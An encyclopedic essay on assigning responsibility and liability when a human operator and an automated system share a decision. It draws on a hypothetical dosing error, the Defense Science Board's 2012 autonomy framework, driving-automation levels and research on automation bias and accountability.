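# Responsibility and liability when a human operator and an autonomous machine share a decision

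## How people and machines share decisions, and what "responsible" can mean

A person and a machine share decision authority when each controls part of what determines a single outcome. This is common in hospitals, where software proposes treatments that clinicians approve, and on roads, where drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. The operator is the person who uses, approves, supervises or can override the machine while it works. When harm follows, courts, employers, investigators and injured people all ask who is responsible, but they often mean different things by the word.

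A hypothetical case shows why it can be hard to decide who is responsible for an injury when a person and a machine share a decision. A dosing program on a hospital ward takes a patient's weight from the electronic record and recommends a dose of a blood thinner. The record stores the weight in pounds, as 154, but the program treats the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the dose the patient needs. The nurse on duty sees the dose and a "confirm" button, but not the weight. The nurse confirms, a pump delivers the drug, and the patient bleeds badly.

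### Five senses of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed how ambiguous the word "responsible" is with the story of a sea captain who lost his ship. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* quotes the passage, in which the captain holds the winter storms responsible for the loss, a criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, a civil court holds him responsible for the lost lives and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths. Hart drew four senses from the story: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity, the ability to understand what a norm requires and act on it, is mostly a precondition of blame, so for shared decisions it is more useful to replace it with moral responsibility and to add accountability.

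Role responsibility means the duties attached to a person's position. A nurse, for example, has a duty to check the drug, the dose and the patient. That duty exists before anything goes wrong, and whether or not the nurse has the means to carry it out.

Causal responsibility is how much a person's or machine's contribution determined the outcome. The nurse contributed, because the pump would not have run without the nurse's confirmation. But the nurse did not set the dose, and most other nurses would probably have confirmed it after seeing the same screen.

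An operator can therefore have a duty to control an outcome but little actual influence over it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes three ways this happens. The operator may lack the authority that the role demands, as when a hospital expects nurses to catch wrong doses but lets only doctors change them. The machine may be too opaque for the operator to judge its output, as when the screen leaves out the patient's weight. Or the operator may have full power to intervene but, given the probabilities involved, seldom change the outcome.

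Douer and Meyer also calculated the human share in a model of a simplified weapon system. A program sorts objects into targets and non-targets, and an operator with separate evidence and the final say decides whether to fire. The operator's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows how the program classified the object. When the program was more than twice as sensitive as the operator in telling targets from non-targets, and both weighed the costs of error alike, that share dropped below 20%. A person can therefore have the final say on every shot and still add little to the result. The model assumes that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the program is, so the figure describes an ideal and not the behaviour of real crews.

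A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, be able to know and consider the likely consequences, and be free to act otherwise. On the ward, the nurse had some control and could have refused to confirm. The knowledge condition is the least clearly met, because nothing on the screen suggested that the program had confused two units. If the screen had read "154 kg" and the patient in the bed had been plainly slight, blaming the nurse would be much more reasonable, even though the nurse's duty would be the same.

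Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It usually depends on fault. The encyclopedia's older entry, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault. The act must have caused the harm, it must have intentionally or negligently created an inappropriate risk of harm, and the harm must be of the kind the act made likely. Some products carry strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, so a company may have to pay for an injury even if nobody in it did anything blameworthy.

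Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of public institutions in the European Union, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and they need only be possible. Transparency alone is not enough. If the hospital publishes the dosing program's logs but no forum has the task of questioning anyone about them, nobody has yet been held to account.

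The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the older encyclopedia entry reviews, advised keeping accountability separate from liability to pay compensation. In the ward example, an insurer might pay the patient within months, but the hospital could still not know who allowed a program that expects kilograms to read a record kept in pounds.

### The parties who may answer

Four parties besides the operator come up repeatedly. The supervisor, or in armed forces the commander, sets the operator's task and working conditions. On the ward, this is the manager who decides how many doses one nurse must confirm in an hour. The deploying organisation is the hospital, which connected the program to its records. The designer decided what the confirmation screen would show. The manufacturer tested the product, sold it and described what it could do. The designer and the manufacturer may be the same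 people in a small firm but may never have met in a large one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds technicians, regulators, resellers and policymakers to the list of people who may share responsibility, and it uses a real set of overdoses to show how their contributions combine. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer treatment, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, explains that a technician could enter wrong data, correct it so that the display looked right, and still begin treatment at a lethal dose. The only sign of trouble was an ambiguous "Malfunction 54" code. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Software errors,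 inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports also contributed. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum used Feinberg's conditions to make it more precise, arguing that the faulty work is typically the programmer's or designer's, while the act that directly caused the harm is typically the user's. On the ward, the designer left the weight off the screen but never touched the pump. Investigators who start from the last human action will reach the nurse first and may look no further.

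The dosing program is not one of these parties. It has causal responsibility, probably more than the nurse does. But most philosophers agree that present computers are not the kind of moral agent that can bear moral responsibility, and critics of the opposite view point out that a machine cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. If no human being meets the conditions for blame either, the case has what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

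### Forms of sharing

How much a person can influence the outcome depends first on how the person and the machine divide the work. The machine has the smallest role when it is a decision-support system. Such a system gathers or analyses information, or recommends an action, and a person makes the decision and carries it out. If the nurse had read the dose from a screen and set the pump by hand, the dosing program would have been only a decision-support system.

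In the invented case, the program went a step further, since the nurse's confirmation started the pump. An operator in this position is *in the loop*, which means the machine doesn't act until the operator approves. An operator *on the loop* supervises a machine that acts unless someone stops it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, makes much the same distinction and adds full human control at one end of the range and a human out of the loop at the other.

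Approval and veto rules differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If a colleague calls the nurse away before the dose appears, the patient gets no drug under an approval rule and the overdose under a veto rule. In Douer and Meyer's model, the operator's share of the outcome can be the same under both rules because the same information passes between person and machine. But the model leaves out time, which a veto rule tends to restrict. According to Cummings, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

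Human approval protects the patient only if the person approving still checks the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. For example, after confirming several hundred correct doses, a nurse may confirm the next one without looking at the chart that contradicts it.

Sharkey's (2018) *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* describes five ways to divide targeting decisions between a human and a program. In the one Sharkey regards as ideal, a human deliberates about a target before any attack begins. In the other four, a program lists targets and a human chooses among them; a program selects one target and a human must approve it; a program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it; or a program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement. Choosing from a list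 gives the human less control than it may seem to, because the program determines which targets are listed.

Two other forms, the hand-over and the override, do not fit on a scale from more human control to less. In a hand-over, control passes from machine to person, or back, during the task, so who is in charge depends on the moment. In an override, the machine takes precedence over the person. With automatic emergency braking, for example, the car brakes because it has detected a danger that the driver has not reacted to in time. A drug pump that blocks any dose above a fixed limit works the same way, and such a pump would have saved the patient on the ward.

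### Four functions and ten levels

A machine may do only part of the work of making and carrying out a decision. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide that work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For example, a control-room alarm may collect and analyse readings automatically but leave the choice and the action entirely to people.

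On the ward, the program acquired the weight from the record, analysed it to produce a dose, and proposed the action. The nurse confirmed the action and the pump carried it out. The nurse took part in only one of these four functions, the choice of action. The mix-up of pounds and kilograms happened earlier, between acquisition and analysis, where no person was checking. If the nurse had typed in the weight by hand, getting the unit right would have been up to the nurse, whose causal responsibility for a wrong figure would have been far greater.

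The degree of automation has its own scale, older than the four functions. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, reproduces its ten levels while objecting that it forces human control and automation onto a single line. In outline:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
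| 2 to 4 | Offers options: a full set, then a short list, then one suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or only when its program calls for it (9) |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

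Approval in the loop corresponds to level 5 and a timed veto to level 6. Researchers still use the scale, though real systems tend to cover only part of it. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that helps people explore data, found five of the ten levels in the systems it examined. At the highest of these, the system acts by itself and then informs the human. One system in the review worked at more than one level, offering several design alternatives in one part and a single next step in another, so a level describes a particular function at a given time and seldom a whole product.

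### Driving levels 2, 3 and 4

Cars have a separate scale, whose numbers do not correspond to Sheridan's. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Most disputes about responsibility arise at the middle levels.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person behind the wheel is still driving and must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the automated system does all of the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions, such as types of road, it is designed for. The person may stop watching but must take over when the system alerts them, so the hand-over is part of the design. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures within that domain, by stopping safely if necessary, and needs nobody to step in.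 Božović (2026) gives Waymo's robotaxis as the current example in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation ...*. A Level 5 car could drive wherever a person can.

SAE assigns a level of driving automation to the feature in use, not the car, so one vehicle can move between levels during a single trip. It also defines the driver's role by what the design expects of the driver, not by what the driver actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role but is neglecting it. The driver also keeps the role when automatic emergency braking briefly intervenes. The SAE standard therefore defines a role responsibility in Hart's sense, but leaves open how much influence the driver had.

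City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that in October 2025, a car in an assisted-driving mode failed to detect a stalled semi-trailer on an expressway in China's Jiangxi province and ran into it, killing a family of three. The driver, whose hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, also failed to notice the trailer. The official investigation named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the primary causes. Under mandatory standards that China released in August 2026, carmakers will bear some of the legal responsibility for accidents at Levels 3 and 4, so who pays will depend partly on which feature was engaged at the moment of impact.

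## Dividing functions and authority before a system is used

Drivers can read in the manual what a Level 3 feature requires them to do. A military drone is harder to classify, because a pilot, a team leader and a commander share the work with several programs, and their roles change during a flight. Someone has to divide this work before the drone enters service, and that division largely determines who will be able to prevent a mistake, and so who can reasonably be held responsible for it.

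In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts offered an early method for dividing functions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Fitts was studying air traffic control when he listed the tasks that suit people and those that suit machines, as an answer to "the problem of dividing responsibility between men and machines". By responsibility, Fitts meant tasks. Such a list can help a designer decide whether a person or a program should watch a screen for six hours, but it doesn't settle who may overrule the program or who must explain a missed signal.

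### The Defense Science Board's 2012 report

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (Defense Science Board, 2012) gives a fuller procedure. The Board is a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its reports do not state official policy. The Department of Defense had asked a Board task force, co-chaired by the roboticist Robin Murphy and James Shields, to find ways of using autonomy more aggressively in military missions, anticipate vulnerabilities and recommend how to overcome the obstacles. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012) summarises the terms of reference, which also mention cutting the cost of weapon systems and the number of people deployed forward.

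The task force mainly wanted the armed services to use autonomy more widely. It concluded that they were neglecting functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, or automatic return to base when communications fail. It blamed poor design, uncoordinated research and wartime haste in Iraq and Afghanistan, where units often first learned to use unmanned systems in combat. Operators and commanders did not trust the machines to behave as intended. The task force hoped to build that trust by dividing work better between people and machines, and it judged success mostly by cost, staffing and mission performance.

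The task force defined autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". It counted anything that people delegate to the machine as autonomous. People delegate some of a drone's functions, keep others, and supervise all of it to some degree, so on this definition a drone is never autonomous as a whole.

Every design team makes such delegations, but the task force found that teams often made them implicitly, without examining how they would affect eventual users. It therefore wanted programme managers to write the delegations down and review them when setting requirements, developing the design and approving it.

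### The dispute over levels of autonomy

The report's best-known recommendation is that the Department abandon "levels of autonomy", the kind of scale Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978. One reason is that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone may hold its course with no help while a person approves every object it identifies. The levels also change during a mission, as people take over some functions and hand back others.

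The task force's other main complaint was that levels draw attention to the machine and away from its joint work with the operator. If a programme manager treats the scale as a roadmap, reaching the next level becomes the goal. Engineers then add functions to the vehicle and neglect the displays that would let an operator confirm that it is still pursuing the mission's priorities. The resulting designs fail when conditions differ from those the designers expected, and units add staff to compensate. The services had also spent significant time and money on competing definitions of autonomy.

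The task force did not blame Sheridan for this. It said he had created a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, which later users mistook for steps of increasing difficulty. The criticism is therefore narrower than the recommendation, because it is a good argument against using levels to plan development but a weaker one against using them to describe an interaction.

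Defenders of levels can also answer the point about mixed and changing systems. In their 2000 model, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already rated each of four functions separately, so one system could have several levels. Under the US Air Force's plan for unmanned aircraft for 2009 to 2047, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, people would keep the ability to change the level to suit the type or phase of a mission. A level set for one function in one phase describes much the same arrangement that the task force wanted designers to record. The task force itself described autonomy as a continuum from human control of every decision to light supervision.

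Levels are also useful outside design. The SAE levels give drivers a simple rule about whether to watch the road, and give legislators a point at which a duty passes from one party to another. That is why China's 2026 standards could assign carmakers some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. This works for cars because there is usually one driver and one main task. In a drone mission, a level shows how much the machine does but not which of several people does the rest. This is a bigger weakness for deciding who is responsible than either of the task force's complaints.

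### Who does the work, and when

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels of autonomy with three views of a design: how people and machines divide cognitive tasks at each rank, how that division changes during the mission, and what the system loses when it gains a capability.

The first of these, the cognitive echelon view, starts with the people and their ranks, or echelons, in the chain of command. At the lowest echelon, a pilot or sensor operator controls the vehicle's movement, sensors and communications. A section leader makes and revises the mission plan and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander assesses the wider situation, chooses between plans and prepares for things to go wrong. A design team lists the functions at each echelon and assigns each one to a person, a computer or both.

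The task force found that most automation was at the bottom of this list. Commanders often matched dozens of aircraft, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software suits such problems. Automating the higher functions affects responsibility more than automating the steering does. A program that assigns the aircraft affects the choices of every pilot below, and a pilot may have no way to question the assignment.

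The timeline view divides the mission into initiation, implementation and termination. Before take-off, software can plan the route and prepare alternatives, and the team can specify what the aircraft may do without approval. During the flight, the aircraft follows waypoints while other software checks for failed actions or obsolete parts of the plan. At the end, the aircraft can process data, fly home and land. People and computers exchange roles between these phases, so a design that names one operator for the whole mission leaves the hand-overs undefined.

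### Five trade-offs

The remaining view concerns side effects. The report compares a system's capacity to a balloon that autonomy can inflate, and lists five trade-offs that can burst it if designers ignore them. They are called fitness, plans, impact, perspectives and responsibility. (A bulleted summary in the report swaps the descriptions of impact and perspectives, but the table and the detailed discussion after it have them the right way round.)

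Fitness is a balance between optimal performance and resilience. An algorithm is only optimal for situations that its designers understood and modelled, so it can be precise in expected conditions but brittle in others. Commanders are also tempted to use all of any new capacity. The Department had expected drones to fly 20 reconnaissance patrols, or "orbits", but demand grew to 85 orbits flown around the clock, and 170 people commonly supported a single combat air patrol. Surprising breakdowns and higher staffing or training costs than promised are signs that a system has too little resilience.

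A program can save computation by assuming that events will go as expected instead of checking thoroughly. But it may then fail to detect that the situation has changed and keep following a plan that no longer makes sense. A design team should therefore assign responsibility for checking the plan separately from responsibility for carrying it out. Otherwise, everyone may do their own part correctly while the mission goes wrong.

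Impact concerns whether to concentrate decisions and resources in one unit or distribute them. An aircraft on a stealth mission, for example, may need to make more decisions on board. Distribution makes coordination harder, and operators may lose track of what distant vehicles are doing. When control is too centralised, commanders micromanage each vehicle.

Dividing functions and authority involves balancing a detailed local view against a wide one. The Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. These figures matter when assigning responsibility for a decision, because the person with the authority to make it may never have received the evidence that the aircraft collected.

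The last trade-off in the report, called responsibility, is between short-term and long-term goals. Suppose a drone is low on fuel above a patrol that is under fire. Staying helps the patrol now, while leaving saves the aircraft for other patrols in the coming weeks. Someone has to decide in advance which goal the software should favour, or who will choose at the time. According to the report, people who delegate such choices well can adjust risks to the mission's goals and context, trust the system more, and concentrate on the mission instead of on managing the vehicle. When they delegate badly, collaboration and coordination break down.

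The report lists four warning signs of a poor balance here:

- avoidable collateral damage in friendly-fire events
- failures of the system that people attribute to human error
- too much or too little trust in the vehicle among the groups that monitor its safe limits
- groups that shift risk or blame for the vehicle to other units or echelons

The second and fourth signs bear most directly on who is responsible. If a unit records a crash as pilot error when the display hid the fault, the record conceals a design decision made years earlier. If the maintenance crew, the pilots and headquarters each describe the same risk as another group's problem, nobody is likely to reduce it. The first sign appears only after people have been hurt (the report cites work on the Patriot missile system in connection with friendly-fire deaths), but a unit can look for blame-shifting after a training exercise.

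The report's example of poor delegation is again the Predator. Moving responsibility for take-off and landing from the pilot to the aircraft could save 30% of the aircraft's operating costs. Here, as for Fitts, "responsibility" means a task that someone or something performs. The example doesn't settle who should explain a bad automatic landing. It could be the pilot on duty, the commander who relied on the function, or the office that accepted the software.

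### An allocation table for one mission

A design team can fill this gap by recording authority and accountability next to each function. In a hypothetical mission, an unarmed drone checks a supply road for obstacles before a convoy leaves. The pilot flies the drone and watches its alerts, the section leader plans the flight, and the mission commander decides whether the convoy goes. An acceptance officer has already tested the software and approved it for service.

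| Phase and function | Proposes | Decides | Can veto | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before flight: set limits on what the program may do alone | Section leader | Mission commander | Acceptance officer, if the limits go beyond what the tests covered | Mission commander |
| Before flight: choose the route | Program | Section leader | Pilot | Section leader |
| In flight: steer between waypoints | Program | Program | Pilot | Pilot for supervision; acceptance officer for the software |
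| In flight: identify obstacles | Program | Pilot | Section leader | Pilot for alerts shown; acceptance officer for obstacles the program misses |
| In flight: change the route | Program | Section leader | Pilot | Section leader |
| In flight, link lost: return to base | Program | Program | Nobody | Mission commander for the rule; acceptance officer for the software |
| Landing | Program | Program | Pilot, above 50 metres | Pilot above 50 metres; acceptance officer below |
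| After flight: declare the road clear | Section leader | Mission commander | Convoy leader | Mission commander |

"Answers" refers to accountability, not to liability or moral blame. The program appears under "proposes" and "decides" but never under "answers". Where two people answer, the table lists what each is accountable for. A team that wants to use Sheridan's levels can add them to the cells. Choosing the route, for example, is at level 5 because the program carries out its suggestion only if a person approves.

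The row with no veto is the most useful to examine. Suppose the link fails and the drone flies home through airspace that helicopters are using. The pilot could do nothing about it, so the person to ask is the mission commander, who approved a direct return path before the flight. When nobody can intervene at the time, the only decision a person can explain is the earlier one that set the rule.

The row on obstacles shows a harder problem. Suppose the program fails to notice a fallen pole lying in shadow. The pilot receives no alert, so the pilot has nothing to approve or reject. The unit could make the pilot answer for missed obstacles as well, but then the pilot would need the raw video and the time to watch it. The Defense Science Board suggested saving that time by replacing the two full-time operators of a small drone with one part-time operator in charge of several drones, whom software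 would alert to objects of interest. A unit that does this and still expects the operator to catch what the software misses has assigned a duty that no one can carry out.

Murphy and Shields listed "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems. A table like this makes them easy to find. There is a gap wherever the person held responsible cannot make or veto the decision and did not set the rule or approve the software beforehand. The team should also check whether the table holds under bad conditions, such as a lost link or a change of shift, since a veto may be useless if the operator has only four seconds to use it.

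### Whether assigning tasks is enough

The Board's three views contain nothing like the last column of the table. Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, discuss the Board's report and describe responsibility as "a set of practices built on the foundation of a distribution of tasks". On this account, the task force distributed the tasks but did not develop most of the practices that should be built on that distribution.

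In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017), the engineering ethicist Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman describe practices as the established ways in which a community understands, evaluates and distributes responsibility. Some are formal, such as a soldier's duty to follow orders, which is written in military codes that court decisions have refined. Others are informal, as when new engineers learn from colleagues what the job demands and what happens to people who neglect it. An entry in a table has force only if practices like these support it. Writing "mission commander" in the last column, for example, will change little if every inquiry in a unit examines only the pilot.

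Johnson and Noorman also want people to settle responsibility early, because a finished design can rule out some ways of assigning it. If a drone has no recorder, for instance, it is hard to establish later what the pilot saw. They also want claims of autonomy to be specific. A manufacturer may call a drone autonomous because it takes off, navigates and lands without help in normal conditions. If an operator must still step in when conditions are irregular, that operator has to be able to follow the aircraft's status at all times. Listing the functions the drone performs alone, and the conditions in which it can do so, makes this duty clear in a way that the word "autonomous" does not.

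Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, adds that a technology does not determine who answers for it, because accepting a machine that nobody fully controls is a separate decision from accepting that nobody will answer for it. Johnson cites the Board's report as a sign that military development may turn from robot autonomy towards supporting human decisions. The report only partly supports this reading, because the task force valued joint work above independent machines but also wanted people to delegate more tasks, and soon.

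The idea of practices has a weakness of its own, because it covers bad practices as well as good ones. A unit that always blames its pilots, for example, has an established way of distributing responsibility. Noorman, in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), describes the responsibility of human actors for robots as the outcome of ongoing negotiations between the people involved. Those people rarely have equal power. A contractor and a procurement office can agree on what the operator must supervise long before anyone has hired the operator. Judging one arrangement better than another requires a standard from outside the negotiation.

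Murphy and David Woods, also a member of the task force, had proposed such a standard in 2009. Their three laws of responsible robotics are alternatives to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which make the robot responsible for human safety. The first, which Technology and Society quotes, forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as their roles require. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as control can pass smoothly to others.

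In the convoy mission, the second law would require the drone to accept a new route from the section leader but refer the same order from a stranger to someone with authority. The third would require it to avoid a hillside without waiting for permission, and not to hand control to the pilot in the last second before impact. An engineer can test these requirements. The first law places the duty not to deploy an unsafe system on "a human" rather than on the robot. It is harder to apply because it does not specify whether that human is the designer, the buyer or the commander.

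In its discussion of the responsibility trade-off, the Board's report says that balanced delegation requires designers to follow these laws. It also calls for better ways to express the limits of what an autonomous function can do. But it does not turn the laws into a procedure or name anyone who must apply them. The report is therefore much more useful for finding out who does what, when and with what trade-offs than for finding out who must explain the result.

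### What later work kept

The framework had some influence inside the Pentagon. In March 2015, a briefing by its autonomy research group, Autonomy COI (2015), repeated the recommendation to adopt the three views. It summarised the timeline view as "dynamic redistribution of responsibility". The phrase describes a hand-over well, but it again implies that responsibility moves with the task. A mission commander who sets a bad rule before take-off still has to answer for it after the program takes over.

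The Defense Science Board's second report on the subject, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), was again meant to speed up adoption. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), it looked at how to widen the use of autonomy across the Department, strengthen demand for it among operational forces and advance the technology faster. The definition of autonomy had changed, however. As Cougaar Software's *Defense Science Board Recommends that DOD Accelerate Adoption of Autonomous Systems* reports it, autonomy now resulted from delegating a decision to an authorised entity that may act within specific boundaries. This wording is more helpful for assigning responsibility than the one from 2012, because a design team can ask who delegated the decision, who authorised the entity and who set the boundaries.

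Three years later, another Pentagon advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board, stated the missing principle when it proposed that human beings remain responsible for the development, use and outcomes of AI systems (reported by Breaking Defense, 2019). The principle covers outcomes as well as tasks, but each organisation must still work out which person is responsible.

Murphy has since applied the 2012 framework to a civilian disaster, the 2021 collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Surfside, Florida, where squads from several agencies made about 600 drone flights. Murphy reports in *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR* that of the four purposes the drones served, only mapping involved autonomous flight, and people still processed the maps by hand. The squads passed over a model with the most advanced automatic obstacle avoidance and chose drones that were reliable,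 versatile and easy to carry and recharge. Processing the data fast enough to share it proved harder than flying. An assessment based on the drones' level of autonomy would have favoured the rejected model and missed the data-processing bottleneck. Murphy calls the framework a good start. Because this is a co-chair's retrospective reading of one case, it illustrates how the framework can be used but does not show that it produces better designs than levels of autonomy do.

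*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a 2025 policy brief, also treats the work as shared. It describes agency, the ability to make choices and act, as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, with more held by one or the other at different points. This is closer to the task force's continuum than to a numbered scale, but it has the same limitation, because a position on a spectrum does not identify any particular person.

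*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony that a person can delegate responsibility and still have it. In the convoy example, the acceptance officer who approved the obstacle-spotting program would still have to explain why it was fit for a shaded road.

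## Designing the interface so that the operator can answer for the decision

An allocation table can make a pilot answer for the obstacles a program reports, but the pilot can explain a decision only if the screen showed the relevant information. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. According to Cummings, the investigation found nothing wrong with the ship's software or hardware. The controllers believed the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing away. Their display did not show the airliner's rate of climb or descent, so during combat they had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and calculate the difference in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator.

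Adding the missing number could fix the usability fault, but Cummings argued in 2006 that the problem goes beyond usability, because an interface also affects whether its users feel that a decision is theirs. Users who don't feel this may examine the evidence less carefully, and may later struggle to justify the result if asked.

### How an interface becomes a moral buffer

Cummings starts from the fact that a decision-support system will sometimes recommend the wrong thing, so someone has to catch the error. But a high level of automation leaves operators mostly monitoring. Their skills fade, they become less aware of the situation, and automation bias sets in. They may also come to feel that the machine is in charge. Cummings cites Sheridan, who warned in 1996 of people "blissfully trusting the technology" and abandoning responsibility for their own actions.

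Distance adds to this. Shortly before Cummings wrote, US forces had used missiles in Iraq that could hit targets more than 1,000 miles away. She relies on the military historian and psychologist Dave Grossman, who reports almost no cases of people refusing to fire from far away but a significant number in hand-to-hand combat. Grossman thinks video screens and thermal sights also create emotional distance.

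A machine's apparent authority can weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. People tend to see a complex system as an agent with a will when it acts by itself and gives little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask about their flight computers, "What is it doing?" Operators who see a program as an expert can feel that they were only following its advice.

Cummings calls the result a moral buffer, an interface or process that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. She distinguishes it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off self-censure in order to do reprehensible things. A buffer exists outside the person's mind and makes disengagement easier, so a designer can build one by accident, even for decent users.

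Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. It predicts well for groups of patients but not for individuals, and its designers recommended using it only for consultation. Cummings fears that overworked staff will get used to its accuracy and start treating its recommendation as the default. The tool would then in effect make the decision, although nobody had chosen to automate it, and a doctor could say that the computer had turned off the life support. She presents this as a danger and doesn't report a hospital where it happened.

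Another example is a military planning program whose help feature appears as a happy, cute dog. The person using it may be committing ships, aircraft, troops and millions of dollars' worth of weapons. Cummings argues that the dog makes it easier to feel detached while planning people's deaths. She considers whether it might relieve the planner's stress, but says that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to do that. This is the weakest of her cases, because she has no evidence that any planner deliberated less because of the dog. An experiment could test this by comparing planners who use the program with and without it.

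Cummings brings together findings about automation bias, obedience and attitudes to computers, and infers that an interface can combine their effects. The paper contains no experiment on moral buffers, and each of the findings it draws on needs checking separately.

### How often people follow a wrong recommendation

The evidence on automation bias is the strongest. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the main experiment in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a program that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the program could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The program gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and for six others it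 recommended something that the instruments contradicted.

On average, students with the program missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the program also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%). All but one followed at least one, and 23% followed all six. Cummings writes that 39 of 40 subjects made this error and "almost always" followed incorrect directives. "Almost always" overstates the result because it confuses how many people made the error with how often they made it.

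The program still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing it would therefore have prevented some errors but caused more elsewhere. The designer's task is to keep the program's help while getting people to check it.

Professional pilots make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots on simulated flights received a false message about an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. They already knew the rule, so teaching it again would probably have achieved little.

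Skitka's most relevant result for Cummings's argument is that students who agreed that the program let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong recommendations (0.66). Cummings would expect this, but the students gave these answers after the flights, and some may have been excusing errors they had noticed.

### Which kinds of accountability help

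If people make these errors because they feel less responsible, having to answer for their work should reduce them. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required people to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. Cummings reports that they made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. What people have to answer for also matters. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) notes that automation bias fell when participants were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already found less of it among people who perceived themselves as accountable for either. A hospital that questions its nurses only about how quickly they confirm doses is therefore unlikely to reduce automation bias.

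The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, imposed airline-type accountability demands on pilots in modern cockpits and found no significant effect on performance. A later analysis of the same pilots found a difference for those who had internalised a sense of accountability. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that an airline could produce the feeling.

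Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check a machine's recommendations more thoroughly. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked participants to select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants warned about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told about their responsibility for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also tended to make better choices.

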